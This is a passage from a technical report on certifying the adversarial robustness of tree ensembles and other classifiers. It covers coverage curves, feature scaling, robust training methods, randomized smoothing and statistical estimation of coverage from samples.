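A simpler model may have more coverage but make more mistakes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) combines the two in one measure: the difference between a model's error rate under attack and the lowest error rate any model could achieve without an attack. This difference is between half and all of the sum of the model's ordinary excess error and its uncovered share, u(r). If a model makes 2 percentage points more errors than the best possible one and has an uncovered share of 6%, its error rate under attack is between 4 and 8 points above the best possible rate.

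The paper also works out how much of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the probability of the positive label, given the input, crosses 50% many times within a small area. A model can follow every crossing, which creates a lot of decision boundary and lowers coverage, or give the whole area one label, which causes errors. Crossings that are close together are not worth following, and the best compromise depends on the radius.

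If inputs with a probability near 50% are rare enough, the unavoidable loss of coverage is proportional to the radius r. Otherwise, it shrinks more slowly than r. In one case the theorem covers, the loss for the hardest distributions is proportional to r^0.75, so making the radius 100 times smaller reduces the loss by a factor of only about 32.

For a fixed ensemble with uniform features, the threshold sum gives an uncovered share at most proportional to r. This is consistent with the result from Zhang and colleagues because they let the model change with the radius, and at a smaller radius the best model follows more of the crossings and so has more boundary.

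### Separated classes and whole numbers

These limits assume that inputs occur wherever a model's boundary might lie. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, require the density of inputs to stay above some positive level across the whole input space. The limits need not hold if the boundary lies in a gap between the classes, as in the earlier one-feature example with no inputs between 0.4 and 0.7.

A gap can keep coverage high at much larger radii even if it contains a few inputs. If 2% of inputs are spread evenly over that gap, a model that switches label at 0.55 has at least 99% coverage up to a radius of 0.075, compared with 0.005 if all inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

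Features that take only certain values can have the same effect. If a feature counts packets and must stay a whole number, the attacker can't change it by less than 1. The curve then stays at 100% until r = 1 and drops there in a single step. If the attacker can enter fractions, the drop comes earlier, at r = 0.5 for a threshold halfway between two whole numbers.

A decision tree can always use a gap between classes to be robust on the training data, but it may have to be very deep. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, call data r-separated if inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart in L-infinity distance. They prove that if such data have d features, each between −1 and 1, some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies all the training data correctly and is robust at every training point. With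 10 features and r = 0.05, this bound allows a depth of 1,200.

The number of leaves can also grow exponentially with the number of features. One example labels inputs by whether an even or odd number of features equal 1. The classes are as far apart as they can be, but with 30 features, any tree that is 60% accurate must have a size of at least 107 million.

Real data is often close to separated. On most of the datasets that Moshkovitz and colleagues tested, removing less than 12% of the points gave a separation of at least 0.05. A model can still be stable on a removed point if it gives that point the same label as its neighbours, but the label may be wrong. The fraction removed is therefore a better guide to certified accuracy than to coverage.

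*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) bounds the error rate of a new classifier built from an existing one. Suppose that removing a share S of inputs leaves a gap between the classes, and that the existing classifier has an error rate of R. The method divides the input space into cells smaller than the gap and gives each cell the label that the existing classifier returns most often there. The new classifier's error rate is at most 2S + 2R, or 10% if S is 3% and R is 2%. To make the new classifier robust as well, the method draws the cells at random so that most inputs lie well inside their own cell.

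A gap in a sample may not exist in the distribution. If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches at 0.5, the distribution has no gap. But in a sample of 100 inputs, the nearest inputs on either side of 0.5 are about 0.02 apart on average, and in a sample of 10,000 they are about 0.0002 apart. A developer can check whether a gap is real by measuring it on samples of increasing size, since a real gap stops shrinking.

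## What do trained models reach, and in what units?

A certified radius is measured in the units of the features the model receives, which developers usually rescale before training. The same radius can therefore correspond to very different changes in the original data.

### What a radius of 0.1 means

One common rescaling maps each feature's range to the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose a credit model uses ages from 18 to 90, incomes from £0 to £200,000, and a yes/no field for home ownership. An L-infinity certificate at radius 0.1 covers simultaneous errors of up to 7.2 years in age and £20,000 in income. It doesn't cover a wrong answer on home ownership, which is a change of 1. A lender can check age against a passport but may have to take the applicant's word on income and home ownership, so this certificate covers more error in age than the lender needs and none in home ownership.

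The conversion also depends on the most extreme value in the data. If one applicant earns £2 million, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to £200,000 of income. Rescaling hardly affects the trees, since each threshold moves with its feature, but it changes what the radius means. If a developer instead divides each feature by its standard deviation, and incomes have a standard deviation of £30,000, a radius of 0.1 corresponds to £3,000. On a natural logarithmic scale, it corresponds to a rise of 10.5% or a fall of 9.5%, whatever the income.

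Categorical features are harder to handle. Gerlach and colleagues number the categories of each field and note that this puts some pairs of categories further apart than others. If "rents", "owns" and "lives with family" are numbered 0, 1 and 2, changing "rents" to "lives with family" counts as twice the change of "rents" to "owns". The usual alternative is a separate yes/no feature for each category. Changing the category then flips two features, so an L0 certificate at radius 1 covers no valid change of category. Counting the original field as one feature avoids this.

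Gerlach and colleagues say that researchers have often chosen radii arbitrarily, and propose using the radius at which attacks succeed on 10% of the inputs that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. If the forest is 80% accurate, its accuracy under attack is then 72%. This is a sensible way to compare training methods across datasets, but the radius depends on how fragile the forest is, not on what an attacker can do. On the three largest or most complex datasets they show, deeper trees led to a smaller radius, so a more fragile forest results in an easier test. Anyone deploying a model needs to start from the errors and manipulations that are plausible in the application.

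### An interval for each feature

The simplest remedy is to give each feature its own interval of allowed changes. Most L-infinity verifiers check a box around the input, and the sides of the box don't have to be equal.

In the running example at (8, 6), if all features share one radius, the tree is stable at every radius below 1, and x₂ sets that limit. With separate intervals, the same prediction is stable if x₁ changes by up to 2 and x₂ by up to 0.9. Intervals can also be one-sided. An applicant might overstate their income but has little reason to understate it, so the interval could run from the stated income down to 20% below it. To draw a coverage curve, a developer can multiply all the intervals by the same factor and plot coverage against that factor.

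### Costs and budgets

With intervals, the attacker can push every feature to its limit at once, whereas a cost budget assigns a cost to each change and limits the total.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara and colleagues, uses the running example tree with scores in its leaves to show why the size of the change needed to reach each leaf matters. From left to right the scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and higher scores favour the positive class. The input (9.1, 0.1) gets 0.2. Raising x₂ past 5 takes a change of just over 4.9 and lifts the score to 0.8. Raising x₁ past 10 takes a change of about 0.9 but lifts the score only to 0.3.

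If each unit of change uses 1 unit of the attacker's budget, a budget of 2 is enough for only the smaller gain. If a unit of x₁ instead uses 10 and a unit of x₂ uses 1, the smaller gain requires about 9 and the larger one 4.9, so a budget of 5 is enough for only the larger gain. In an ensemble, the attacker combines such changes across trees, and the prediction has a certificate if no combination within the budget flips it.

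The guarantee is only as good as the estimates of what it costs an attacker to change each feature, and realistic estimates are hard to obtain. Calzavara and colleagues use a cruder version on two Twitter spam datasets. Earlier researchers had identified the features a spammer can change at low cost, which are 8 of 15 for spam accounts and 4 of 25 for spam links. The first test checks whether the score moves by more than a set amount when any one low-cost feature takes any value. The second checks whether the score falls by more than a set amount when all the low-cost features change. The third checks whether the score stays close to its original value when every feature moves by a small number of standard deviations.

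Calzavara and colleagues' models passed all three tests on 100% of the test inputs and lost at most 2 percentage points of accuracy. This does not mean 100% coverage, because a bounded change in score can still flip a prediction whose score was close to the cut-off. They had no tool that could run the tests on ordinary models, so we can't tell whether those would have passed too.

### When the real change is of another kind

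*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that a random forest with 99.98% accuracy lost 73 percentage points under perturbations computed against a neural network, even though each feature could change by only 0.01. No verifier could therefore certify an accuracy above about 27% for this forest at that L-infinity radius. The "categories" in the title are types of attack, such as scanning and flooding, not categorical features.

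The paper describes 0.01 as 1% of the feature range, but its features are measured in standard deviations and include port numbers, timestamps and the protocol encoded as a number. If port numbers have a standard deviation of 20,000, a change of 0.01 turns port 80, which carries ordinary web traffic, into port 280. The paper acknowledges that some of its changes may not correspond to real traffic. Zaro's random forest had a certified detection rate of about 99% at radius 0.5, but with a different scale and threat model. Both figures are hard to interpret without their lists of features and scales.

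The intrusion study also lists "certified robustness metrics", but it computes them as the average distance between samples of the same class. That calculation does not use the classifier, so the result cannot certify the classifier's robustness.

Sometimes an entire input field is missing or out of date. In *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) replace groups of features with neutral baseline values until the label flips, and count the groups replaced. They start with the group whose loss weakens the prediction most. They tested whether this procedure finds confident predictions that fail under separate random masking and noise. When staff could review 20% of cases, it caught 88.9% of these fragile predictions, compared with 31.8% to 37.4% for scores based on the model's confidence.

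Despite the title, Cenacchi and colleagues say this is not a formal robustness certificate. The order of removal can hide a weakness. If income and bank balance carry the same information, losing either barely matters, so both rank low, but losing both might flip the decision. An L0 certificate that counts each original field as one feature would give a formal guarantee. At radius 2, it would cover the loss of any two fields, whatever valid values replace them.

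### Distance along the forest's own paths

Mahler's certificate measures the change between two inputs by the routes they take through the trees. Each node has a weight that reflects, for example, how much its split helps to separate the classes. The distance δ between two inputs is the rescaled sum of the weighted steps between their leaves. Mahler represents each input x as a vector φ(x), with one entry per node, so that the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors equals δ. A linear model computes the score g(x) = w·φ(x) + b, and the sign of the score is the prediction.

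The certificate follows in one step. The scores of x and x′ can differ by at most the length of w times √δ, so the prediction is the same for every x′ with

δ(x, x′) < (|g(x)| / ‖w‖)².

If the score is 0.6 and w has length 2, the radius is 0.09. This radius can't be converted to pounds or years at a fixed rate, because an input can move any distance inside its box without using up any of the radius.

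A deployer who replaces the forest with the linear model can still get a certificate in ordinary units. Each number in φ(x) depends only on whether x passes through a particular node, so the linear model is a tree ensemble with the same thresholds and new leaf values. The verifiers described earlier therefore apply to it directly.

### Training with the attacker in mind

An ordinary training algorithm picks the split that best separates the training data. A robust splitting rule assumes an attacker will move each point near the threshold to whichever side is worse.

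A small example has one feature and six training points, with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45 in class A and 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9 in class B. A threshold at 0.5 classifies all six correctly, but at radius 0.1 an attacker can push 0.45 and 0.55 across it, so only four are robust. A threshold at 0.325 misclassifies 0.45, but no point is within 0.1 of it, so the other five are robust. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.325 therefore loses one correct answer on clean data and gains one under attack.

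Andriushchenko and Hein build this into boosting. For each candidate split, they compute an upper bound on the whole ensemble's worst-case loss under attack, and they choose the split and leaf values that minimise it. They prune each tree after growing it, which ensures that every added tree lowers the bound on the training data. The table shows their 2019 results for boosted trees of depth 4, with perturbations measured in L-infinity distance and features scaled from 0 to 1. An exact solver computed the certified accuracies.

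| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 19.0% | 93.4% |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3% | 72.7% | 44.8% | 64.3% |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 96.6% | 93.1% | 62.4% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 10.4% | 96.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
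| Traffic signs, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 79.1% |

The largest gains are on image data and breast-cancer, where robust training lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points. On diabetes, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points, and more than a third of test inputs still had no prediction that was both correct and certified at a radius of 5% of each feature's range. The diabetes figures are probably closer to what a lender or hospital should expect, because the classes in that dataset overlap.

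Training on attacked examples, a standard defence for neural networks, did less well than minimising the bound. On breast-cancer, it gave a certified accuracy of 73.0%, against 93.4%. Accuracy was lower on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where robust trees reached 41.5% clean accuracy and 25.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

Robust splitting also works for random forests. Vos and Verwer's algorithm, GROOT, finds the best robust split at each node and evaluates each candidate in constant time. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared several kinds of robust ensemble on six datasets, including credit, malware and card fraud data, and allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification. GROOT forests and a faster version of an earlier robust splitting rule gave clearly the best accuracy for their training time, both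 with and without attacks. Some slower methods, mostly TREANT, did not finish on the larger datasets, even after Gerlach and colleagues cut these to 10,000 samples.

Training time was a poor predictor of total time, because the methods that trained quickly and performed well typically produced models that were slow to verify. A developer who verifies every candidate model while tuning may therefore spend far more time on verification than on training.

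### Keeping thresholds apart

Large-spread ensembles address that problem. In an ensemble designed for radius r, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2r apart, so an attacker can use each feature against at most one tree.

The original version, from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, starts with a random forest that has several times as many trees as needed. The algorithm picks the trees that conflict least and pushes their conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. This can lower accuracy substantially. On REWEMA, a malware dataset, the clean accuracy of a 101-tree forest fell from 98% to 88% at an L-infinity radius of 0.015, while certified accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. On webspam, at a radius of 0.0006, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 85% and certified accuracy rose only from 81% to 82%.

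Calzavara and colleagues later applied the idea to boosting by modifying LightGBM, a boosting library, to reject any threshold too close to one used by an earlier tree. The accuracy loss almost disappears, probably because each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. In the table, the lower end of the range for ordinary boosted trees is the share of inputs that a verifier certified within 10 seconds each. The upper end also includes the inputs it could neither certify nor rule out in that time.

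| Dataset | Distance | Radius | Ordinary | Large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webspam | L-infinity | 0.0004 | 82–98% | 97% |
| Webspam | L-infinity | 0.0008 | 61–97% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts or dresses | L-infinity | 0.005 | 92–94% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts or dresses | L-infinity | 0.015 | 47–89% | 88% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | L-infinity | 0.03 | 75–95% | 97% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | L0 | 1 pixel | 56–98% | 99% |
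| MNIST, 2 or 6 | L0 | 3 pixels | 23–65% | 96% |

On webspam at radius 0.0008, certified accuracy rises from 61% to 96%, but most of that gain could come from easier proofs, because the ordinary model may have been almost as robust. With three changed pixels on MNIST, the ordinary model reaches at most 65%, so the large-spread model really is more robust.

With L-infinity distance, clean accuracy was unchanged to the nearest percentage point. With L0 and L1 (the sum of the changes to all features), it fell by at most 3 points. Robustness did not always improve. On Fashion-MNIST at an L1 radius of 0.15, the large-spread model was robust on 66% of inputs, compared with 72% for the ordinary model.

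Each large-spread figure comes from a model trained for that radius, so the rows do not form one model's curve. A developer can get such a curve by training one model for the largest radius of interest, because that model also satisfies the spacing rule at every smaller radius.

The spacing rule suits data with hundreds of features, like the webspam and image sets. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.1, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can test any one feature. A dataset with ten features then allows at most 16 trees if each tree tests three features. Many credit models would need more trees than the rule allows at that radius.

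### Smoothing without sampling

Randomized smoothing usually estimates how often a model gives each label under random noise. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate that frequency exactly for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. They group the stumps by feature. Because the noise on each feature is independent, they can add the features' contributions one at a time and track the probability of every possible total.

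Suppose three stumps test different features and, under noise, vote for the predicted label with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. At least two do so with probability 0.902. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, the certified L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.902), or about 1.29σ. The certificate holds with certainty because there is no sampling error. It applies to the smoothed model, which the deployer must run in place of the original ensemble.

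A model needs to be trained for the noise used in smoothing. On the breast-cancer dataset with σ = 1, an ensemble trained on clean data had an accuracy of only 26.3% after smoothing. An ensemble trained for the noise had 100% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy was 97.1% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 86.1% at 0.5 and 30.7% at 0.75. Reporting only the result at 0.5 would hide the steep drop between 0.5 and 0.75.

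The loss in clean accuracy varied by dataset. On sandals and sneakers, the boosted version's clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.2%, and its certified accuracy was 84.2% at an L1 radius of 0.5. On MNIST's 2 and 6, its clean accuracy did not fall, and its certified accuracy was 89.6% at an L2 radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the earlier method of Wang and colleagues.

For tabular data, the most useful results cover numerical and categorical features together. Horváth and colleagues allow an L2 change in the numerical features along with arbitrary changes to a few categorical ones. They report balanced certified accuracy, which averages the certified accuracy of the two classes, for the Adult income dataset and a credit dataset.

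| Categorical fields changed | Adult, L2 radius 0 | Adult, 0.25 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, L2 radius 0 | Credit, 0.25 | Credit, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 73.9% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 61.7% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 47.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 46.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 26.0% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 31.4% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.4% |

A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 50% in every cell, because it would be stable everywhere and right about one class. On the credit data, allowing a single false categorical answer lowers the certified score to 52.7%, and also allowing a small numerical change lowers it below 50%, a drop that the top row alone does not show.

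### Soft splits

The hard threshold itself can also be changed. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) replaces it with a gradual transition. For a threshold θ and half-width h, an input counts fully towards the left branch up to θ − h, fully towards the right branch from θ + h, and partly towards both in between. The algorithm finds the best threshold on each of many random resamples of the data and sets h according to how much these thresholds vary.

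The output then changes continuously with the input, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez prove a limit on how fast it can change. This limit is proportional to the number of leaves that contribute to a prediction, the depth of the tree and the steepest slope of any transition, which is 1/(2h) for the narrowest one. Dividing a prediction's lead over the runner-up by this limit gives a radius within which the label cannot change. The proof requires that the evidence from different leaves doesn't conflict too much for either the original or the attacked input.

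Suppose we soften only the root of the running example tree, with θ = 10 and h = 1, and keep x₂ at 6. The score rises linearly from −1 at x₁ = 9 to +1 at x₁ = 11, so it never changes by more than 1 per unit of x₁. At x₁ = 9.5 the score is −0.5, and the certificate covers any change below 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the label switch at x₁ = 10. At x₁ = 8 the score is −1, so the certificate covers only changes below 1, although the label would not switch until x₁ had risen by 2. The certified radius in this example can never exceed h, because the score stays at −1 or +1 outside the transition.

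Large radii therefore need wide transitions, which blur the model's decisions. The limit also gets looser in deeper trees. With 8 contributing leaves, a depth of 5 and h = 0.05, the product of the three factors is 400. Even if the remaining constants were 1, a lead of 0.4 would give a radius of only 0.001. If more than half of the resamples give the same threshold, the formula sets h to zero, which brings back the hard split and leaves no certificate.

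Soft splits did not reduce accuracy on clean data. Across 30 tabular datasets, the method was on average 2.6% more accurate than the next best rule learner. That comparison doesn't measure robustness, so the case for using soft splits to produce certificates depends on the theorem. The theorem's radii are likely to be small for all but the simplest trees.

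## How is coverage estimated from a sample?

Mapping the whole stable region in advance, as Calzavara and colleagues do, is realistic only for very small forests. For larger ensembles, a developer can run a verifier on a random sample of inputs and use the results to estimate coverage over the distribution P.

### Counting certificates

The simplest method is to fix the model and the radius, draw n fresh inputs from P, try to certify each one and count the certificates. Each draw has probability C(r) of landing in the stable region, so with an exact verifier the count follows a binomial distribution.

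Suppose the verifier certifies 950 of 1,000 inputs. If the true coverage were 93.7%, a sample of this size would contain 950 or more stable inputs only 5% of the time, and if it were lower, such a count would be even rarer. The developer can therefore report coverage of at least 93.7% at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is 93.2%.

If a share u of inputs is uncovered, the probability that the verifier certifies all 3,000 inputs in a sample is (1 − u)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when u is just under 0.1%. So if every input in the sample is certified, the developer can claim at 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs are uncovered. A bank that processes a million payments a day could still have 1,000 a day without a guarantee.

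These bounds assume that the developer chose the radius before seeing the results. A developer who tries ten radii and reports the one with the best result has ten chances to be misled by a lucky sample. Computing each bound at 99.5% confidence ensures that all ten hold together with 95% confidence, and lowers the bound for 950 certificates from 93.7% to 92.9%. The same problem arises when a developer verifies twenty candidate models on one sample and keeps the best, but the developer can solve it by verifying the chosen model on a fresh sample.

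### Why training inputs don't count

Counting certificates on the training data can overstate coverage, because tree-learning algorithms often place a threshold midway between two training values, which keeps the training inputs away from the threshold. For example, if a single feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches at 0.5, a tree trained on 100 inputs puts its threshold in the middle of the gap between the two classes. At radius 0.005, the tree's true coverage is 99%, because 1% of new inputs fall within 0.005 of the threshold. But in about 74% of training sets, no training input lies that close, so the coverage measured on the training data would be 100%.

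The sampled inputs also need to be independent. A thousand network flows from a single scan may be near-copies, and if one is stable, nearly all of them will be. They then provide little more information than one flow, but the binomial formula would count them as a thousand independent samples.

### Verifiers undercount and attacks overcount

An incomplete verifier fails to certify some stable inputs. The lower bound on coverage remains valid but may be far too low, and a larger sample doesn't help, because the verifier misses the same share of inputs in any sample. Andriushchenko and Hein report results from both an exact solver and their quick per-tree bound. For ordinary boosted trees on the cod-rna dataset, certified accuracy was 62.4% with the solver and 52.9% with the per-tree bound. On MNIST digits 2 and 6, it was 10.4% with the solver and 0% with the per-tree bound. For the trees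 they trained to withstand attacks, the two methods differed by at most half a percentage point on all eight datasets.

An attack, by contrast, can overestimate coverage. If the developer counts every input on which the attack fails as stable, the count includes inputs that a better attack would flip, so a binomial "lower bound" computed from that count can exceed the true coverage.

A verifier and an attack can together give lower and upper bounds on coverage. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, a verifier certifies 950, an attack changes the prediction on 20, and the other 30 remain undecided. The certificates imply that coverage is at least 93.7%, and the successful attacks imply that it is at most 98.7%, each at 95% confidence. Running an exact solver on the 30 undecided inputs would narrow the range.

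That often takes much less time than solving every input exactly. On the HIGGS model that Chen and colleagues verified, the exact solver would take 47 days for 1,000 inputs, while computing their clique bound would take about 22 minutes.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* warns that random sampling may not be acceptable in a safety case unless the samples have a clear mathematical relation to the property required for safety. The binomial count has such a relation if a proof covers all allowed changes to each sampled input, but not if each input is only tested with random changes.

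### All radii at once

Certifying at one radius gives one point on the coverage curve. Blohm and colleagues' method, probably approximately global robustness, uses the same sample for every radius and every level of the model's confidence in its prediction. This report calls that confidence the score, to distinguish it from the statistical confidence level. In a forest, the score could be the share of trees that vote for the winning label.

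Each input is a point in a plane, with its score on one axis and its distance to the nearest input with another label on the other. The inputs that violate a guarantee such as "every prediction with a score of at least 0.9 is stable up to radius 0.1" lie in one corner of the plane, where the score is at least 0.9 and the distance is below 0.1. Every other combination of score threshold and radius defines its own corner.

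A sample is called an ε-net if it contains at least one point from every corner whose probability is ε or more. If a corner contains no sample point, its probability must then be below ε. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))).

Since s appears on both sides, it has to be solved for numerically. With ε and δ both 0.01, s is about 6,820. The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension of the corners, meaning the largest number of points from which corners can pick out every subset. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, classes or trees, though each local check may take longer on a larger model.

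If the developer fixes one score and one radius in advance, 459 inputs without a failure would be enough for the same 1% limit at the same confidence level. The ε-net needs about fifteen times as many inputs because it allows the developer to choose both after seeing the results.

The 1% is a share of all inputs, so if only a fifth of inputs reach the chosen score, up to 5% of those could be exceptions. Blohm and colleagues use the same sample to estimate what share of inputs reach the score. Also allowing for error in that estimate raises the required sample size to about 7,040.

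The developer sets the radius for a given score to the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least that score. Suppose three inputs have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and distances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05. The radius is then 0.05 for a score of 0.9 but only 0.01 for scores of 0.7 and 0.6, because a fragile prediction limits the radius for its own score and every lower one.

Because the ε-net method allows no exceptions, its radius can be far smaller than necessary when unstable inputs are common. For the running example tree, with one feature changing at a time, coverage is 99% at a radius of 0.052. A single tree's label has no vote share to filter by, so the ε-net method has to use the smallest distance in the entire sample, which is typically about 0.0008 for 6,820 inputs. A binomial count on the same sample supports a much larger radius. At radius 0.035, it would typically find about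 46 unstable inputs, few enough to show at 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs are uncovered. The ε-net method is therefore worth using mainly when almost all high-scoring predictions are stable.

### What the experiments tested

Blohm and colleagues tried the method on 40 neural networks that classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In some trials, the local check was an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradient towards another label. Each of these trials used 989,534 images to bound exceptions among high-scoring predictions at 1%. Other trials used a verifier, auto_LiRPA, with 31,635 images and a bound of 5%. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds to about five hours.

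In 211 of 230 trials, results on separate test images stayed within the promised limits at every score. In the two worst settings, about 1.7% of the high-scoring test images were less robust than promised, exceeding the 1% limit. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the violations to particular splits of the data.

One likely cause is that they created the samples by adding random noise to images held back from training, which were a fifth of the training data. That is 12,000 images at most, so the 989,534 samples included, on average, more than 80 noisy copies of each image. The theorem applies to the distribution of noisy copies, and its limit loosens quickly if the real distribution differs. A bank with a million past applications that it had kept out of training would not need to add noise.

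### The guarantee depends on the local check

The theorem works with any procedure that returns a distance for each input, and its guarantee applies to that distance. A sound verifier returns a lower bound on the true distance, so the guarantee covers every allowed change. PGD returns the distance to the closest adversarial example it found, so the guarantee is only that PGD would rarely find a closer one on new inputs. Blohm and colleagues measured the test images with the same kind of check as the sample, so the 211 successful trials support the sampling step but can't show whether PGD missed any adversarial examples.

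For tree models, the wrong local check could make the coverage estimate badly misleading. Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing classifier lost little accuracy under the ZOO attack but failed badly under Square Attack. With ZOO as the local check, the method would have reported high coverage at 99% confidence, and a larger sample would only have made the developer more confident in that estimate. Verifiers for tree models can supply sound distances instead. At 1.29 seconds each, certifying 6,820 inputs to the HIGGS model would take about two and a half hours.

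### Proofs for confident predictions only

A stricter approach uses no sample and allows no exceptions among high-scoring predictions. The verifier runs two copies of the model side by side and searches for a pair of nearby inputs where one gets a high score and the other gets a different label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced the first automated method of this kind, for networks with two to five outputs.

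Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, look for the smallest lead over the runner-up class that guarantees a prediction is stable. In one experiment, they asked how large a lead a digit classifier's "2" needs so that blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the middle of the image can never turn it into a "3". Their tool found the exact answer within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were about a third of that value because the samples missed the most confident predictions that could be flipped, so anyone relying on those estimates would have trusted predictions that an attacker could change.

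More recent tools handle larger networks. The verifier in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works on a network with more than 500 input features. It can also check a weaker property, which is violated only if both inputs in a pair have high scores. This property resembles Leino and colleagues' definition of global robustness, with low-scoring predictions in place of abstentions. According to the paper, the property holds trivially if no input can reach the required score.

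Trees are particularly difficult here because their scores can jump. In the running example, (10, 6) and (10.01, 6) lie in leaves with opposite labels. If each leaf gives its label with full confidence, no score is high enough to rule out a flip.

Large-spread forests avoid this problem, since an attacker can use each feature against at most one tree. With 101 trees and 10 features, the attacker can change at most 10 votes, so any label with 61 or more votes keeps its majority. This holds for every input and requires no sampling or verifier. To estimate coverage, the developer only needs to measure how often the predicted label gets at least 61 votes. If it does on 900 of 1,000 fresh inputs, coverage is at least 88.3% at 95% confidence.

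### Robustness risk

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the "robustness risk", the probability that a random input has an allowed change that breaks the model's robustness. This risk is the uncovered share u(r) if "breaks" means that the label changes, and 1 minus the accuracy under attack if it means that the label becomes or already is wrong.

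Estimating the true risk to within ε in either direction takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². For an ε of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the standard formula gives about 26,500 inputs, whatever the true risk is. The ε-net needs fewer because it only has to rule out corners that contain no failures.

Li and colleagues then relax the requirement. An input counts as robust if at most a share t of random changes within the radius flips its label. This replaces the attacker with noise unless t is zero. Their results for a classifier of handwritten characters show how much depends on t:

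| Tolerated share of label-flipping changes, t | Inputs counted as robust |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.0% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 86.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 trillion | 73.5% |

An attacker needs only one such change, so, apart from estimation error, coverage can't be higher than the last figure and may be much lower.

Ordinary random sampling can't detect events this rare. With 100,000 random changes per input, it found no violations at the two stricter levels. Li and colleagues instead use multilevel splitting, which keeps the random changes that come closest to flipping the label, makes variations of them and repeats the process. Because this is slow, they ran it on only 60 of the 800 inputs behind the figures in the table and used a regression to predict the results for the rest. The sampling theorem doesn't cover errors in those predictions.

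Splitting would also struggle on trees. It relies on measuring which changes bring the label closer to flipping, but a tree ensemble's score is constant inside each box, so small changes often don't affect it. A tree verifier can search directly for a change that flips the label.

Their choice of distribution could transfer more easily. They draw inputs from a probabilistic program that generates new characters stroke by stroke, so they can produce as many independent samples as they like. A lender could do the same with a simulator of loan applications, but the coverage figure would then apply to simulated applicants.

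### Proxy certificates

The quick test from Zargarbashi and colleagues, which they call a proxy certificate, gives a yes-or-no answer for each input, whereas the methods so far estimate one number for a distribution. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the model once and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. The full randomized smoothing certificate it replaces takes 1,950 model calls.

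The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method that uses held-out examples to limit a system's average error. The developer runs the full certificate on n unlabelled calibration images and notes which ones it does not certify. Only these could be approved by mistake. The developer then picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of uncertified images that the proxy approves) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

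The formula counts the next image as one more member of the group, and the extra 1 accounts for the worst case for that image. If the calibration images and the next image come from the same distribution and their order carries no information, the average rate of false approvals is at most α.

That limit applies to clean images. The added noise limits how much an attacker can raise an image's approval probability. At L2 radius 0.14 and the experiments' noise level, an attack can raise it from 2.7% to at most 5%. The developer therefore sets α to 2.7% to keep false approvals under attack below 5%. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may then approve at most 12 that lack a certificate.

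On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this gave the following results with an error limit of 5% under attack:

| L2 radius | Full certificate | Proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – |

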